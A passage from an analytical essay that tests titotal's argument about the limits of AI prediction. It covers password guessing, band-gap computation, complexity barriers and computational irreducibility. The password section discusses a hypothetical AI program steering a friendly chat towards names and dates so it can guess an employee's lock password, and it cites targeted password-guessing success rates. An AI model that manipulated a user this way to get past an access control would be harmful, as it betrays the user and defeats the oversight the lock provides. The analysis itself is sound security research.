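P(z | x) = Σ P(z | y) P(y | x) = Σ P(z | y) P(y) = P(z),

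where the sums run over all possible chats. The first step holds because the program has only the chat to work from, and the second because the chat does not depend on the name. The profile is therefore also equally likely whatever the name, and by Bayes' theorem it leaves the probabilities of the names unchanged. A month of computing produces a longer z and the same result. Information theorists call the general rule the data-processing inequality: processing the chat can never increase the average amount it reveals about the name.

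The forum post *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* raises a fair objection to applying the inequality too loosely. It argues that people do gain information with their eyes closed, in every sense except a mathematical one, because they can unpack what they already have. If the employee says that the cat arrived during the 2002 World Cup, a program produces useful information by working out the employee's age at the time. It can do so only because the remark already depended on the date, so the computation makes an existing link usable, whereas the inequality concerns links that don't exist.

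titotal describes the correlation here as "zero, or close to zero", and the second description is the accurate one. The stranger probably lived in the same country as the family, and the chat gives some idea of the employee's age and nationality, so the program can lean towards names that were popular there and then. That might raise the chance from 1% to 2%. To do much better, it would need the employee to mention the cat by name, in which case hardly any computation would be necessary.

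### How people choose passwords

Real passwords are less evenly spread than the patterns in the invented case. Another forum post, *humans are insecure password generators*, compares guessing them to guessing the first digit of a number, where 1 is a better first guess than 9.

In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau (2012) measured how uneven password choices are. For 48 hours in May 2011, a server at Yahoo! counted the passwords of 69,301,337 users as they logged in. Bonneau never saw the passwords. The server combined each one with the same secret random value, hashed the result, and kept a tally for each hash. It could not give every user a different salt, because two people with the same password would then have produced different hashes. Destroying the secret value before the analysis prevented anyone from testing guesses against the tallies.

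The most common password belonged to 1.08% of users. A guesser who knows the overall distribution but nothing about the person would guess correctly on the first attempt for about one user in 93. That is 180 times the 0.006% success rate in the invented case, which treats all patterns as equally popular, and about a trillion times the rate in titotal's worst case.

Further guesses add less and less. Ten guesses reach about 1.8% of users by the study's detailed estimate, which Bonneau rounds to "around 1%" as a rule of thumb. Breaking into half of the accounts takes about as much guessing as if everyone had chosen uniformly from three million strings. In the sample, 42.5% of users had a password that no one else shared. Not all of those passwords are random, since a pet's name followed by a house number may also be unique. In most of the earlier studies Bonneau reviews, 10% to 40% of passwords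 had no obvious meaning, so the 40% of random strings in the invented case is at the high end.

titotal's example of a useful clue is that the employee is a native English speaker. Bonneau tested clues of this kind by comparing two guessers with 1,000 attempts each. One tried the passwords most popular among all users, and the other tried those most popular in the target's own group. Against English speakers, the general list succeeded 7.9% of the time and the English list 8.0%. About four-fifths of the users had chosen English as their language, so the general list was mostly an English list already. French speakers were the more interesting case, with 5.0% for the general list and 10.0% for the French one. The largest improvement for any language was a factor of 2.2, for Portuguese, which is worth just over one bit.

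Age mattered less. For users aged 55 and over, a list for their age group raised the rate from 6.5% to 7.3%. A guesser using the list for the wrong sex had 10% to 15% fewer successes than with the right list.

Traits had a larger effect on how confident a guesser should be. The share of users with their group's most common password ranged from about 3% in the weakest group to 0.18% among people who had voluntarily changed their password five or more times. It was about 0.22% among users of Yahoo!'s shopping service, who had a payment card on file. Bonneau treats the effect of the card as minor because these users' passwords were no harder to guess than anyone else's once an attacker had millions of attempts. But titotal's program has only one attempt, and a single guess was about a fifth as likely to succeed against these users as against users overall.

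The lock in the scenario protects something important, so the figure for cautious users is probably the better starting point. Yahoo! also imposed few password rules at the time, and a lock that rejects common passwords would rule out the program's best guess. In *The science of password guessing* (2012), a blog summary of the work, Bonneau suggests that either people choose passwords in a skewed way however motivated they are, or years of demands from websites have worn them down to the same few habits. Bonneau finds the first explanation more plausible.

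### What personal details add

Language and age are weak clues because millions of people share them. Details specific to one person can be much stronger, because people put names and dates in their passwords. The sample passwords in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) include 19890807, which looks very much like a date of birth.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) notes that developers could train a model to estimate a user's most likely passwords from facts about that user. Such a model would approximate the posterior directly, without simulating the user's brain. Zou, An and Wang (2025), in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, trained such models and tested them on real leaked passwords. Given personal details, their system guessed the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 attempts, depending on the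 dataset.

That was 15% to 46% better, in relative terms, than the best earlier method. The improvement is solid but small next to the 200-fold gain in the invented case, which fits the idea that the details themselves set most of the limit. General ability with language isn't enough, either. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) gave made-up user profiles to three open models with no special training, and they guessed poorly. The models were very small, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

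A password from another account is an even better clue. *Targeted online password guessing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) combined one such password with personal details and guessed correctly within 100 attempts for over 73% of normal users and over 32% of security-savvy users. Li and Wang excluded the easiest cases, people who had reused exactly the same password, and guessed correctly for 25.4% of common users and 10.3% of security-savvy ones. They cite research in which 20% to 59% of users reuse passwords unchanged and another 21% to 33% alter them slightly. An employee would have no reason to type an old password into a chat, so these rates don't apply to titotal's program.

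Zou, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character*, measured how much clues about the password itself help a guesser. A guesser who had personal details and ten attempts did 47% to 82% better after learning the password's length. Learning one character as well roughly doubled the success rate, to between 7% and 29%. For a random password, learning a character would multiply the chance by 62, as the previous section explained, but the chance would still be close to zero. Passwords that people make up are easier to guess to begin with, so even a doubling lets a guesser find many more of them.

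| What the guesser knows | Guesses | Share of users guessed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| How popular each password is | 1 | 1.08% | Bonneau |
| How popular each password is | 10 | about 1.8% | Bonneau |
| The same, for English speakers | 1,000 | 8.0% | Bonneau |
| Personal details | 100 | 12.5% to 31.6% | Zou, An and Wang |
| Personal details, length and one character | 10 | 7% to 29% | Zou, Wang and Duan |
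| A different password of the same person | 100 | 25.4% (security-savvy: 10.3%) | Li and Wang |
| Another password and personal details | 100 | over 73% (security-savvy: over 32%) | Wang and colleagues |

The rows come from different populations and websites, so small differences between them mean little. Only the first row gives a result for a single guess, which is what titotal's program gets.

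We can roughly estimate the others. If a system ranks its guesses well, the first succeeds at least as often as the average of the first hundred. The 12.5% to 31.6% success rate for personal details within a hundred guesses therefore implies at least 0.13% to 0.32% for the first guess. Working backwards from the results of Zou, Wang and Duan gives a success rate for personal details alone of perhaps 2% to 10% within ten guesses, which implies at least 0.2% to 1% for the first. The true first-guess rates are probably higher than these minimums, because the earliest guesses are the best.

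### What text reveals about its writer

The program has no file of personal details, so it has to get them from the conversation. titotal expected that an AI could infer broad traits from chat, and this has held up well. *SPARC* (2026), a paper about transcribed speech, describes the best-known test. In it, Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could infer personal attributes from the comments of 520 real Reddit users. This doesn't require a large model, since relatively simple programs picked up sensitive traits from Reddit comments in *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026).

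The clearest results are for age. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) used comments written by language models playing 300 different characters. The researchers had a language model read the comments, then tried to predict each character's age from a small sample of the numbers inside the model, without looking at the text. Their average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. They came within five years for 47.7% of the characters, compared with 24.0% for the median guess. Real people may be harder to predict than these characters.

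This is impressive profiling but of limited use for guessing a password. Suppose the employee's password is their date of birth and the program somehow has this information. Knowing the employee's age to within five years leaves 11 possible birth years, or about 4,000 dates, so a first guess would succeed 0.025% of the time. If the employee mentions that Friday is their fortieth birthday, the program can work out the exact date.

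The other traits that researchers test have the same weakness. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) comes closest to titotal's setting, since in one of its tasks a model reads what someone typed to ChatGPT and guesses the person's location, gender, age, occupation, place of birth, marital status, income and education. *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses a similar list and instructs the model to answer "Unknown" when the texts don't support an inference. Of these traits, place names are the most likely to appear in a password. Income and education could help only by pointing to groups with different habits, and Bonneau's comparisons suggest that this helps little.

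Some studies also set an easier test than a password lock does. The instructions in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) allow three guesses for each trait, and many traits have only a few possible values.

Models can also be confidently wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on writing whose style did not match the stereotype for the writer's age, and they misjudged the age with badly calibrated confidence. In ordinary data, formal writers are often older, so a model that relies on this pattern will usually be right, but it will misjudge people who break it. The program in titotal's example has only one person to get right. If it becomes too sure of the employee's age, it may move the correct password down its list.

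However, the program takes part in the conversation and can steer it towards family, pets or birthdays. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research suggesting that people disclose more than they intend to when a chatbot is persuasive or seems human. A week of friendly conversation could well produce the names and dates that make targeted guessing work. The program's best chance comes from these details rather than from any deep reading of the employee's psychology. No study listed above follows the whole path from a chat to a password. Researchers have separately measured how well programs get personal details from conversation and how well they guess passwords from such details, and errors in the details would lower the success rates of the guessing.

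### Habitual and randomly generated passwords

If the employee made up the password out of habit, the chance of a correct first guess is small but not negligible. For an ordinary user on a site with few rules, 1% is a reasonable starting estimate, and a chat full of names and dates might raise it to a few per cent. For a cautious employee whose lock rejects common passwords, a fraction of 1% seems more likely. These figures are estimates from related evidence, since no one has run titotal's experiment. They support the essay's prediction that the program would fail, but "infeasible" is too strong for something that might work once in a hundred attempts.

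One LessWrong reader thought even this was too pessimistic. They had tried to guess a password about ten times in their life and succeeded on the first try twice. Taken at face value, two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The reader acknowledged that selection effects weaken the argument. People rarely try to guess a password unless they have a hunch, for instance because they know the owner well, and they remember successes better than failures.

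The same reader pointed out that selection can also help the program. titotal may be sure of having picked an unpredictable password, but other people are less careful. The reader asked whether a superintelligent AI might be able to predict an important password at least once, and was not confident either way. For habitual passwords, the answer is probably yes. If 100 employees at different companies each guard a lock of this kind, and a program has a 1% chance of guessing each employee's password on its first try, the probability that at least one program gets in on its first guess is about 63%.

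Conversation doesn't help the program guess a randomly generated password unless the employee reveals part of it. The machine picked the characters without using any information about the employee, so the argument about the cat's name applies in full. The program's chance of guessing the password remains at most one in 8.4 × 10^17, however well it models people. Even with a million such employees, its chance of guessing any of their passwords would be about one in 840 billion.

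However, the password must be properly random. *Vibe Password Generation*, a 2026 study by the security company Irregular, tested the latest GPT, Claude and Gemini models and found that they all generated weak passwords, including some that looked strong. An employee who asked a chatbot for a random password would get one that follows the chatbot's usual patterns. If the program behind the lock was the same chatbot or a closely related model, it might be able to guess the password by responding to the same request.

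## Estimating the cost of computing the answer

The chat log leaves out facts the program would need to determine the password. titotal also gives the example of a perfect crystal's band gap, which the predictor can't finish calculating even with every relevant fact.

Electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, which fall into ranges called bands. In a semiconductor or an insulator, the band gap is the width of the range of forbidden energies between the highest filled band and the lowest empty one. It is about 1.1 electronvolts in silicon at room temperature and about 5.5 in diamond. The gap determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it too. titotal asks how long a computer would need to calculate the band gap of a previously unseen material to within 1%, given the material's structure and chemical makeup.

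### The exact calculation

Physicists know the law that governs the electrons, which is the Schrödinger equation. Its solution is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. To handle it on a computer, a physicist can divide space into a grid with K points along each of the three dimensions, or K³ points in all. A single electron can be at any of these points, so its wavefunction is a list of K³ numbers. With two electrons, every position of the first can occur with every position of the second, so the list has K³ × K³ entries. With N electrons it has

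(K³)^N = K^(3N)

entries. The repeating unit of table salt contains a sodium atom with 11 electrons and a chlorine atom with 17. For 28 electrons and ten points per dimension, the wavefunction has 10^84 entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (usual estimates are around 10^80).

The list is this long because electrons repel one another. If they didn't, the physicist could store a separate list of 1,000 numbers for each electron, or 28,000 numbers in total. Repulsion makes the likely positions of each electron depend on where all the others are, which separate lists can't record.

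Some of the entries are redundant because electrons are identical. Swapping two of them changes only the sign of the entry, so the physicist needs only one entry for each set of 28 positions. That still leaves about 2 × 10^54 entries (more if one includes the electrons' spin), over ten thousand times the number of atoms in the Earth. A grid of ten points per dimension is very coarse. Using 20 points would multiply the original 10^84 entries by 2^84, or about 2 × 10^25.

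titotal's second example, titanium dioxide, contains an error that doesn't affect the conclusion. The essay gives its repeating unit 1,000 electrons, and so about 10^3000 entries. In rutile, the commonest form, the unit has two titanium atoms with 22 electrons each and four oxygen atoms with eight each. That makes 76 electrons and 10^228 entries.

A quantum computer could store such a wavefunction in far less space. Ten quantum bits can encode one electron's position among about 1,000 points, so 280 could encode the positions of all 28 electrons. But the computer would still have to find the right wavefunction, and titotal warns that quantum computers speed up only particular kinds of calculation. In 2023, titotal thought they might well work for quantum chemistry, but not for many years.

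### Buying accuracy with time

In practice, physicists solve easier equations that give approximate answers. The most popular approach, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the wavefunction with the electron density at each point. For the salt crystal, that means 1,000 numbers instead of 10^84. But nobody has a usable exact formula for how electrons interact in terms of their density alone, so DFT approximates it.

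The simplest common approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform electron gas of the same density. A more accurate method, GW, also calculates how the other electrons rearrange when one electron enters or leaves. The band gap depends on both of these processes.

The computing time for LDA grows roughly as N³ and for GW as N⁴, where N is the number of valence electrons, the outer electrons involved in bonding. titotal supposes that a supercomputer with 128 processor cores needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 valence electrons. For simplicity, titotal also assumes that the two methods differ only in how fast their computing times grow, so GW takes N times as long as LDA.

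| Valence electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, which complexity theorists would call efficient, but a calculation that takes 19,000 years is still impractical. In the month that titotal allows the password-guessing program, this computer could handle about 3,500 electrons with LDA and about 460 with GW.

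Faster hardware helps these methods much more than it helps the exact one. A computer 1,000 times as fast would let a physicist treat ten times as many electrons in the same time with LDA, and 5.6 times as many with GW. With the exact wavefunction, the physicist could add only one more electron, because each added electron multiplies the number of entries by 1,000.

GW takes longer than LDA but is more accurate. LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. For GW, titotal uses results that Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues published in 2006. A fast version still missed some gaps by 20% or more. The full version was occasionally spot on, but it was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal admits that the question about 1% accuracy was a trick question, because no method that was practical to run guaranteed it for every material.

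Running the same methods for longer would not fix this. Diamond's repeating unit has only two atoms and eight valence electrons, so GW takes little computation there. The 8% error comes from the approximation itself. A finer grid would bring the calculation closer to the value GW predicts, which is wrong. The physicist needs a better approximation, which tends to take more computation.

Rough answers are still useful for narrowing down a search. Suppose a lab has 1,000 candidate materials with 100 valence electrons each. Running GW on all of them would take titotal's computer 69 days. Running LDA on all of them first would take 17 hours, and running GW on the 100 most promising would take another seven days. LDA will wrongly rule out some good candidates, but that is acceptable if the lab needs only one suitable material.

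### A real lump of silicon

These estimates are for an ideal crystal. For a real lump of silicon, there is also the barrier of missing information mentioned earlier, because its unknown impurities and condition can easily change the band gap by more than 1%. The band gap of pure silicon shrinks from 1.17 electronvolts near absolute zero to 1.12 at room temperature, a change of about 4%. If the atoms don't form a regular crystal, the gap can be around 1.7 electronvolts. High concentrations of impurities narrow the gap.

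Making the calculation far more accurate than the facts it relies on has little benefit. Suppose the unknown state of the lump leaves an uncertainty of 4%, and the calculation adds an independent error of 1%. The combined uncertainty is √(4² + 1²), or 4.1%. Cutting the calculation error to 0.1%, however much computing time that took, would reduce the total only to 4.0%. If most of the uncertainty is about temperature, measuring the temperature with a thermometer would reduce the total far more.

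### Worst cases and particular cases

Growth rates describe whole families of problems, but a predictor usually has to solve just one member of the family. titotal mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. It is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time method for solving every case of it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P and NP are different, no such method exists. titotal notes that there is nevertheless a fast way to find a route within 50% of the best one. (The guarantee requires that a direct trip is never longer than a detour.)

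The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* objects to conclusions people draw from such results and cites titotal's remark that a plan is incomputable if any one of its steps is. NP-hardness rules out only a method that is fast on every case. A particular case may have regularities that make it easy, or a good rule of thumb may solve it. In 2006, for example, mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, even though the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits.

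A LessWrong reader made the same objection to titotal and extended it to uncomputable problems. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, but people answer the question for many programs by running them.

*10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, which is too strong. Cryptographers look for problems that seem hard in typical cases as well as in the worst one, and billions of people rely on cryptography based on those problems. A commenter on the post also expects some cryptographic algorithms to withstand even a superintelligence. But the objection is right that knowing a problem is NP-hard isn't enough to estimate how long a given case will take, which requires examining the case itself.

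The LessWrong reader also complained that titotal informally uses "incomputable" to mean "computationally intractable". Calculating a band gap to within 1% may be intractable for some materials, but it isn't uncomputable in the way the halting problem is, and titotal does speak of intractability in replies to readers. Later in the essay the meaning changes again, and a step of a plan counts as computable if someone could carry it out within the first few tries with almost no experimentation. A step can fail that test because facts are missing, even if the calculation needs little computation, so the word covers both missing information and intractable computation.

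### The AlphaFold objection

Protein folding is the best-known example of a calculation that turned out to be easier than it looked. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and simulating the forces that fold it takes a huge amount of computation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 instead predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, called it the biggest success of AI in science so far. One of titotal's readers asked whether it basically refuted the band-gap example. Both problems have extremely complicated equations and had only mediocre approximations, but for protein folding, a neural network trained on known structures then did far better than any earlier method.

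titotal replied that AlphaFold had only shown that the limit on accuracy was higher than people thought for that particular problem. Two problems in different fields need not be equally hard. titotal put AlphaFold's accuracy at about 90% rather than 99.9%, which is similar to DFT, and guessed that earlier folding methods had relied on human rules of thumb, which are easier to beat than a known equation. Another reader gave a physical reason for treating the two differently. Researchers can often model a protein classically, with bonds of a fixed stiffness, but the band gap is a quantum effect through and through.

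According to *A critique of Yudkowsky’s protein folding heuristic*, AlphaFold could succeed even though general models of folding are NP-hard because living things use only a tiny and highly structured part of all possible sequences, with a few thousand families of folds. The sequences that make the general problem hard hardly resemble natural proteins. For each new protein, AlphaFold also draws on known structures, related sequences from other species, and the parameters it learned in training. The post compares those parameters to what complexity theorists call advice, which is information prepared ahead of time to help with many later cases.

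Password attackers prepare in the same way. If a company hashes its passwords without a salt, an attacker can hash every likely password once, sort the results, and then look up each stolen hash almost instantly. A different salt for each user makes that preparation useless.

Extra information can reduce the computation needed to make a prediction. If a protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape, a predictor with unlimited computation would gain nothing from related sequences in other species, but those sequences save a real computer a great deal of computation.

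The post goes too far in saying that a method specialised for natural proteins is "guaranteed to fail" on other proteins. If P and NP are different, NP-hardness means that any fast exact method fails on some sequences, but those sequences could be rare.

The computation needed to predict a band gap depends heavily on how general the question is. titotal asked for 1% accuracy on an arbitrary material, which includes the most difficult ones. Another reader suggested that a clever theorist who cared only about diamond could find special tricks for it. That seems plausible and would not contradict titotal's claim.

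### Machine learning and band gaps since 2023

titotal's own view of machine learning in 2023 was that it could be neither ruled in nor ruled out as a solution. The essay expected it to speed up DFT, for instance by supplying better starting guesses, and to extend DFT results to larger systems. It would not make the results more accurate, because a model that learns from DFT calculations also learns their errors. But titotal allowed that better formulas for the interaction between electrons might improve accuracy.

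Developers have since avoided the inherited errors by training on better data, so machine learning has improved accuracy as well as speed, at least for molecules. Skala, a learned formula that Microsoft Research released in 2025, was trained on highly accurate calculations for small molecules. It predicts the energy needed to break such molecules into atoms to within about one kilocalorie per mole, the accuracy that chemists usually want, using about as much computation as ordinary DFT.

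A better formula doesn't automatically give better band gaps for solids, because the usual way of reading a gap off a DFT calculation would give a wrong value even with the exact formula. Physicists have known this since the 1980s. The forum post *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* argues more broadly that materials involve poorly understood interactions at many scales, so AI developers cannot simply train on simulations as they do in robotics. That is only indirect evidence about band gaps, which belong to the better understood part of the field. titotal's doubt that anyone could guarantee accuracy within 1% for every material has held up better than the expectation that machine learning would mostly save time.

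### Which barriers have proofs

titotal writes that there is "a hard, mathematical limit" to the accuracy that anyone can achieve in finite time. For a given computer and a given time there must be some limit, but no one has worked out where it lies for band gaps. The figure of 10^84 is the cost of one method, which is to write out the whole wavefunction.

Any algorithm that solves a problem gives an upper bound on the number of steps the problem requires. To show that a computation barrier is real, someone has to prove a lower bound, which is a minimum number of steps that every possible method needs, including methods nobody has thought of yet. The perfect secrecy of the one-time pad has been proved against every possible method, so no faster algorithm can weaken it. Most of the computation barriers that people rely on have no such proof. The evidence for them is that capable people have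 looked for a faster method and haven't found one.

The signature scheme HAWK shows how far that evidence can be trusted. A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that would resist quantum computers. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the rotation between two lattices that are rotated copies of each other, where a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Experts had reviewed HAWK in two rounds over two years.

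Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The model found a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but they had not established whether an attacker could find one. For the smallest version of the scheme, the expected number of steps needed to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. At 10^10 steps a second, the time falls from 58 years to half a minute.

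The new attack still takes exponential time, so the larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the original level of security. But HAWK would then have lost many of its advantages over its competitors. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Anthropic's model also attacked weakened versions of established ciphers. These ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds, and researchers test them by removing some of the rounds. For AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, the model found an attack on seven of the ten rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but an attacker would still need the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which no one could collect. For LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, the best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds took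 2^86 steps, while the new one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Neither attack works on the full cipher. AES has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher, and the improvement in attacks on it was by far the smallest of the three. This fits the idea that long scrutiny is better evidence of security than short scrutiny, though three cases can't establish it.

The absence of a published attack may also be weaker evidence than it used to be that nobody has found one. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that Aaronson was "virtually certain" in November 2026 that AI labs were withholding cryptographic breakthroughs.

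This also applies to the employee's password. The estimate of 2.7 million years to recover a random password from a slow hash assumes that a program has to try the candidates one by one. A flaw in the hash could reduce the time to an afternoon. The figure for a program that has only the chat log does not depend on any such assumption.

#### A refuted assumption

Theorists often prove that a problem is hard by assuming that another problem is hard. One common assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time grows exponentially with n, even if a better method can lower the base below 2.

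An OpenAI model disproved the hypothesis in October 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes an algorithm that takes less than exponential time and polynomial memory, and also counts the solutions. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic announced a disproof too. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* says that hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who had long doubted it, felt vindicated. Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose it, was surprised but said that the work built around it would not disappear.

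Those studies validly prove that certain problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Because the hypothesis is false, the proofs no longer show how much time the problems need. The security proof for the public-key scheme that Ghosal and colleagues built on the planted clique problem also depends on conjectures, which could turn out to be false, as the hypothesis did in October.

An algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still take far too long. For example, 2^√n eventually grows more slowly than any exponential, but at n = 10,000 it is 2^100, or about 10^30. The new algorithm also does not run in polynomial time, so it does not settle P versus NP.

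#### Multiplication and Fourier transforms

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that n log n steps would be enough, and half a century later Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, found a method that achieves this. Many researchers believed that no one could do better, because decades of attempts to find a faster method had failed. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer steps. According to a summary quoted by thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, this is probably the most shocking result in a release of 722 manuscripts, but the method isn't practical.

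The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, can also now be computed in fewer steps. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken about n log n steps for a signal with n samples. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI got slightly below that in October and in November published a method that takes about n√(log n) steps. This time the method came with a proof that no linear circuit (a calculation that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants) can do substantially better. For a signal with a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method would be at most four or five times faster if each of its steps took as long as a step of the standard method.

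#### The matrix exponent

The computation needed to multiply matrices is another barrier that has now been proved. An n-by-n matrix is a square grid of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two of them takes about n³ operations. Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.37. The exponent could not fall below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually.

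OpenAI reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026, and in November proved that no method can go lower. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that Aaronson was less surprised by the number than by the fact that anyone could prove an exponent greater than 2 at all. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the exact bound. Any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices needs at least

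n^(9/4) / 2

multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are free. The computer-checked version covers circuits without division.

The proof works by contradiction, starting from the task of checking whether any item occurs twice in a list. If someone could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4, they could combine the circuits for many separate lists into one circuit smaller than the known lower bound for such checks.

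The proven minimum amount of computation for a problem may be small. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the textbook method takes about 10^12 multiplications. The theorem proves only that any exact method for general matrices needs at least 500 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. The theorem also applies only to methods that compute the exact product of any two matrices using arithmetic alone. Someone who needs only an approximate product, or whose matrices consist mostly of zeros, may be able to use a method with fewer multiplications.

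Proofs of this kind are rare because they have to cover every possible method. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes a field of research into why it is so hard to prove that problems are hard. Theorists have been able to prove little about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates like those in a computer chip. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, they had only shown that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the length of the input for problems comparable to checking a list for duplicates. Then Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a slightly stronger bound inside OpenAI's matrix paper, where it was an intermediate step. Under this bound, checking n items takes at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. This is far below the exponential bounds that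 would show a search to be hopeless.

#### The permanent and P versus NP

Another result of November 2026 does prove that the number of arithmetic operations a calculation needs grows faster than any polynomial. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of the same huge set of products, and only the signs differ. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the example of a 13-by-13 matrix, for which each sum has more than six billion terms. A shortcut calculates the determinant of such a matrix with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no family of arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can calculate it for matrices of every size.

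Estimating the work needed to compute the determinant by counting its terms gives a figure millions of times too high, so arguments from large numbers need care. The 10^84 entries of the salt crystal's wavefunction are a reason to expect the exact calculation to be hard, but they don't prove that every accurate method must be slow.

The result on the permanent is the arithmetic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but it doesn't settle P versus NP, because an ordinary program can do more than add and multiply. That question was still open on 3 December 2026. If P equals NP, there is a polynomial-time method for reversing password hashes, though it might still be too slow to use. In Ya Libnan's report, the cryptographer Nicky Mouha says that almost all cryptography would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

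Aaronson now feels that a proof that P and NP are different may not be far off. Such a proof would show that no fast method solves every case of the hardest problems in NP. That would not be enough to guarantee that password hashes are safe, because their safety depends on a particular hash function being hard to reverse for the passwords people actually use.

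## Looking for a shortcut: computational irreducibility

Some calculations, such as finding a determinant, have a shortcut that saves almost all of the apparent work. The physicist Stephen Wolfram believes that many processes have no such shortcut. Predicting the state of one of these processes after a million steps takes about as much work as running it for a million steps, even when the exact rule and starting state are known. Wolfram coined the term "computational irreducibility" for this in 1984, argued for it in a 1985 physics paper, and made it a central theme of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

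### Two rules worked by hand

Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, coloured white (0) or black (1), that changes in steps. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a new colour to each colouring, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Wolfram numbers them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight new colours as a binary number. The rule and the starting row determine every later row, so computation is the only possible barrier to prediction.

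Rule 102 compares each cell with its right-hand neighbour. The new colour is the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Starting from five cells, 10110, the rule gives

10110 → 1101 → 011 → 10 → 1.

Each row is one cell shorter than the one before because the rightmost cell has no cell to its right to be compared with. Reaching the final 1 took ten updates, but comparing the first and last of the five starting cells, which differ, would have been enough.

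To see why, take three neighbouring cells a, b and c, and write ⊕ for exclusive-or. After one step, the first two cells are a ⊕ b and b ⊕ c. After two steps, the first cell is

(a ⊕ b) ⊕ (b ⊕ c) = a ⊕ c,

because the two copies of b cancel. Two steps of Rule 102 therefore compare each cell with the one two places to its right. By the same argument, four steps compare it with the cell four places away, and 2^n steps with the cell 2^n places away. Finding a cell's colour after 1,024 steps takes one operation. Running the rule would take 1,024 + 1,023 + ... + 1 = 524,800 updates.

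The shortcut takes more operations when the number of steps is not a power of two. The number 1,000 is the sum of six powers of two, so the predictor makes six jumps, and the answer depends on 2^6 = 64 starting cells. Combining them takes 63 operations, compared with 500,500 updates.

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. It first combines the cell and its right-hand neighbour with "or", which gives 1 if at least one of the two is 1. The cell's new colour is the exclusive-or of that result and the left-hand neighbour. From a single black cell, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, so the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. As the pattern grows, its left side shows some regularity, but the centre column still looks random.

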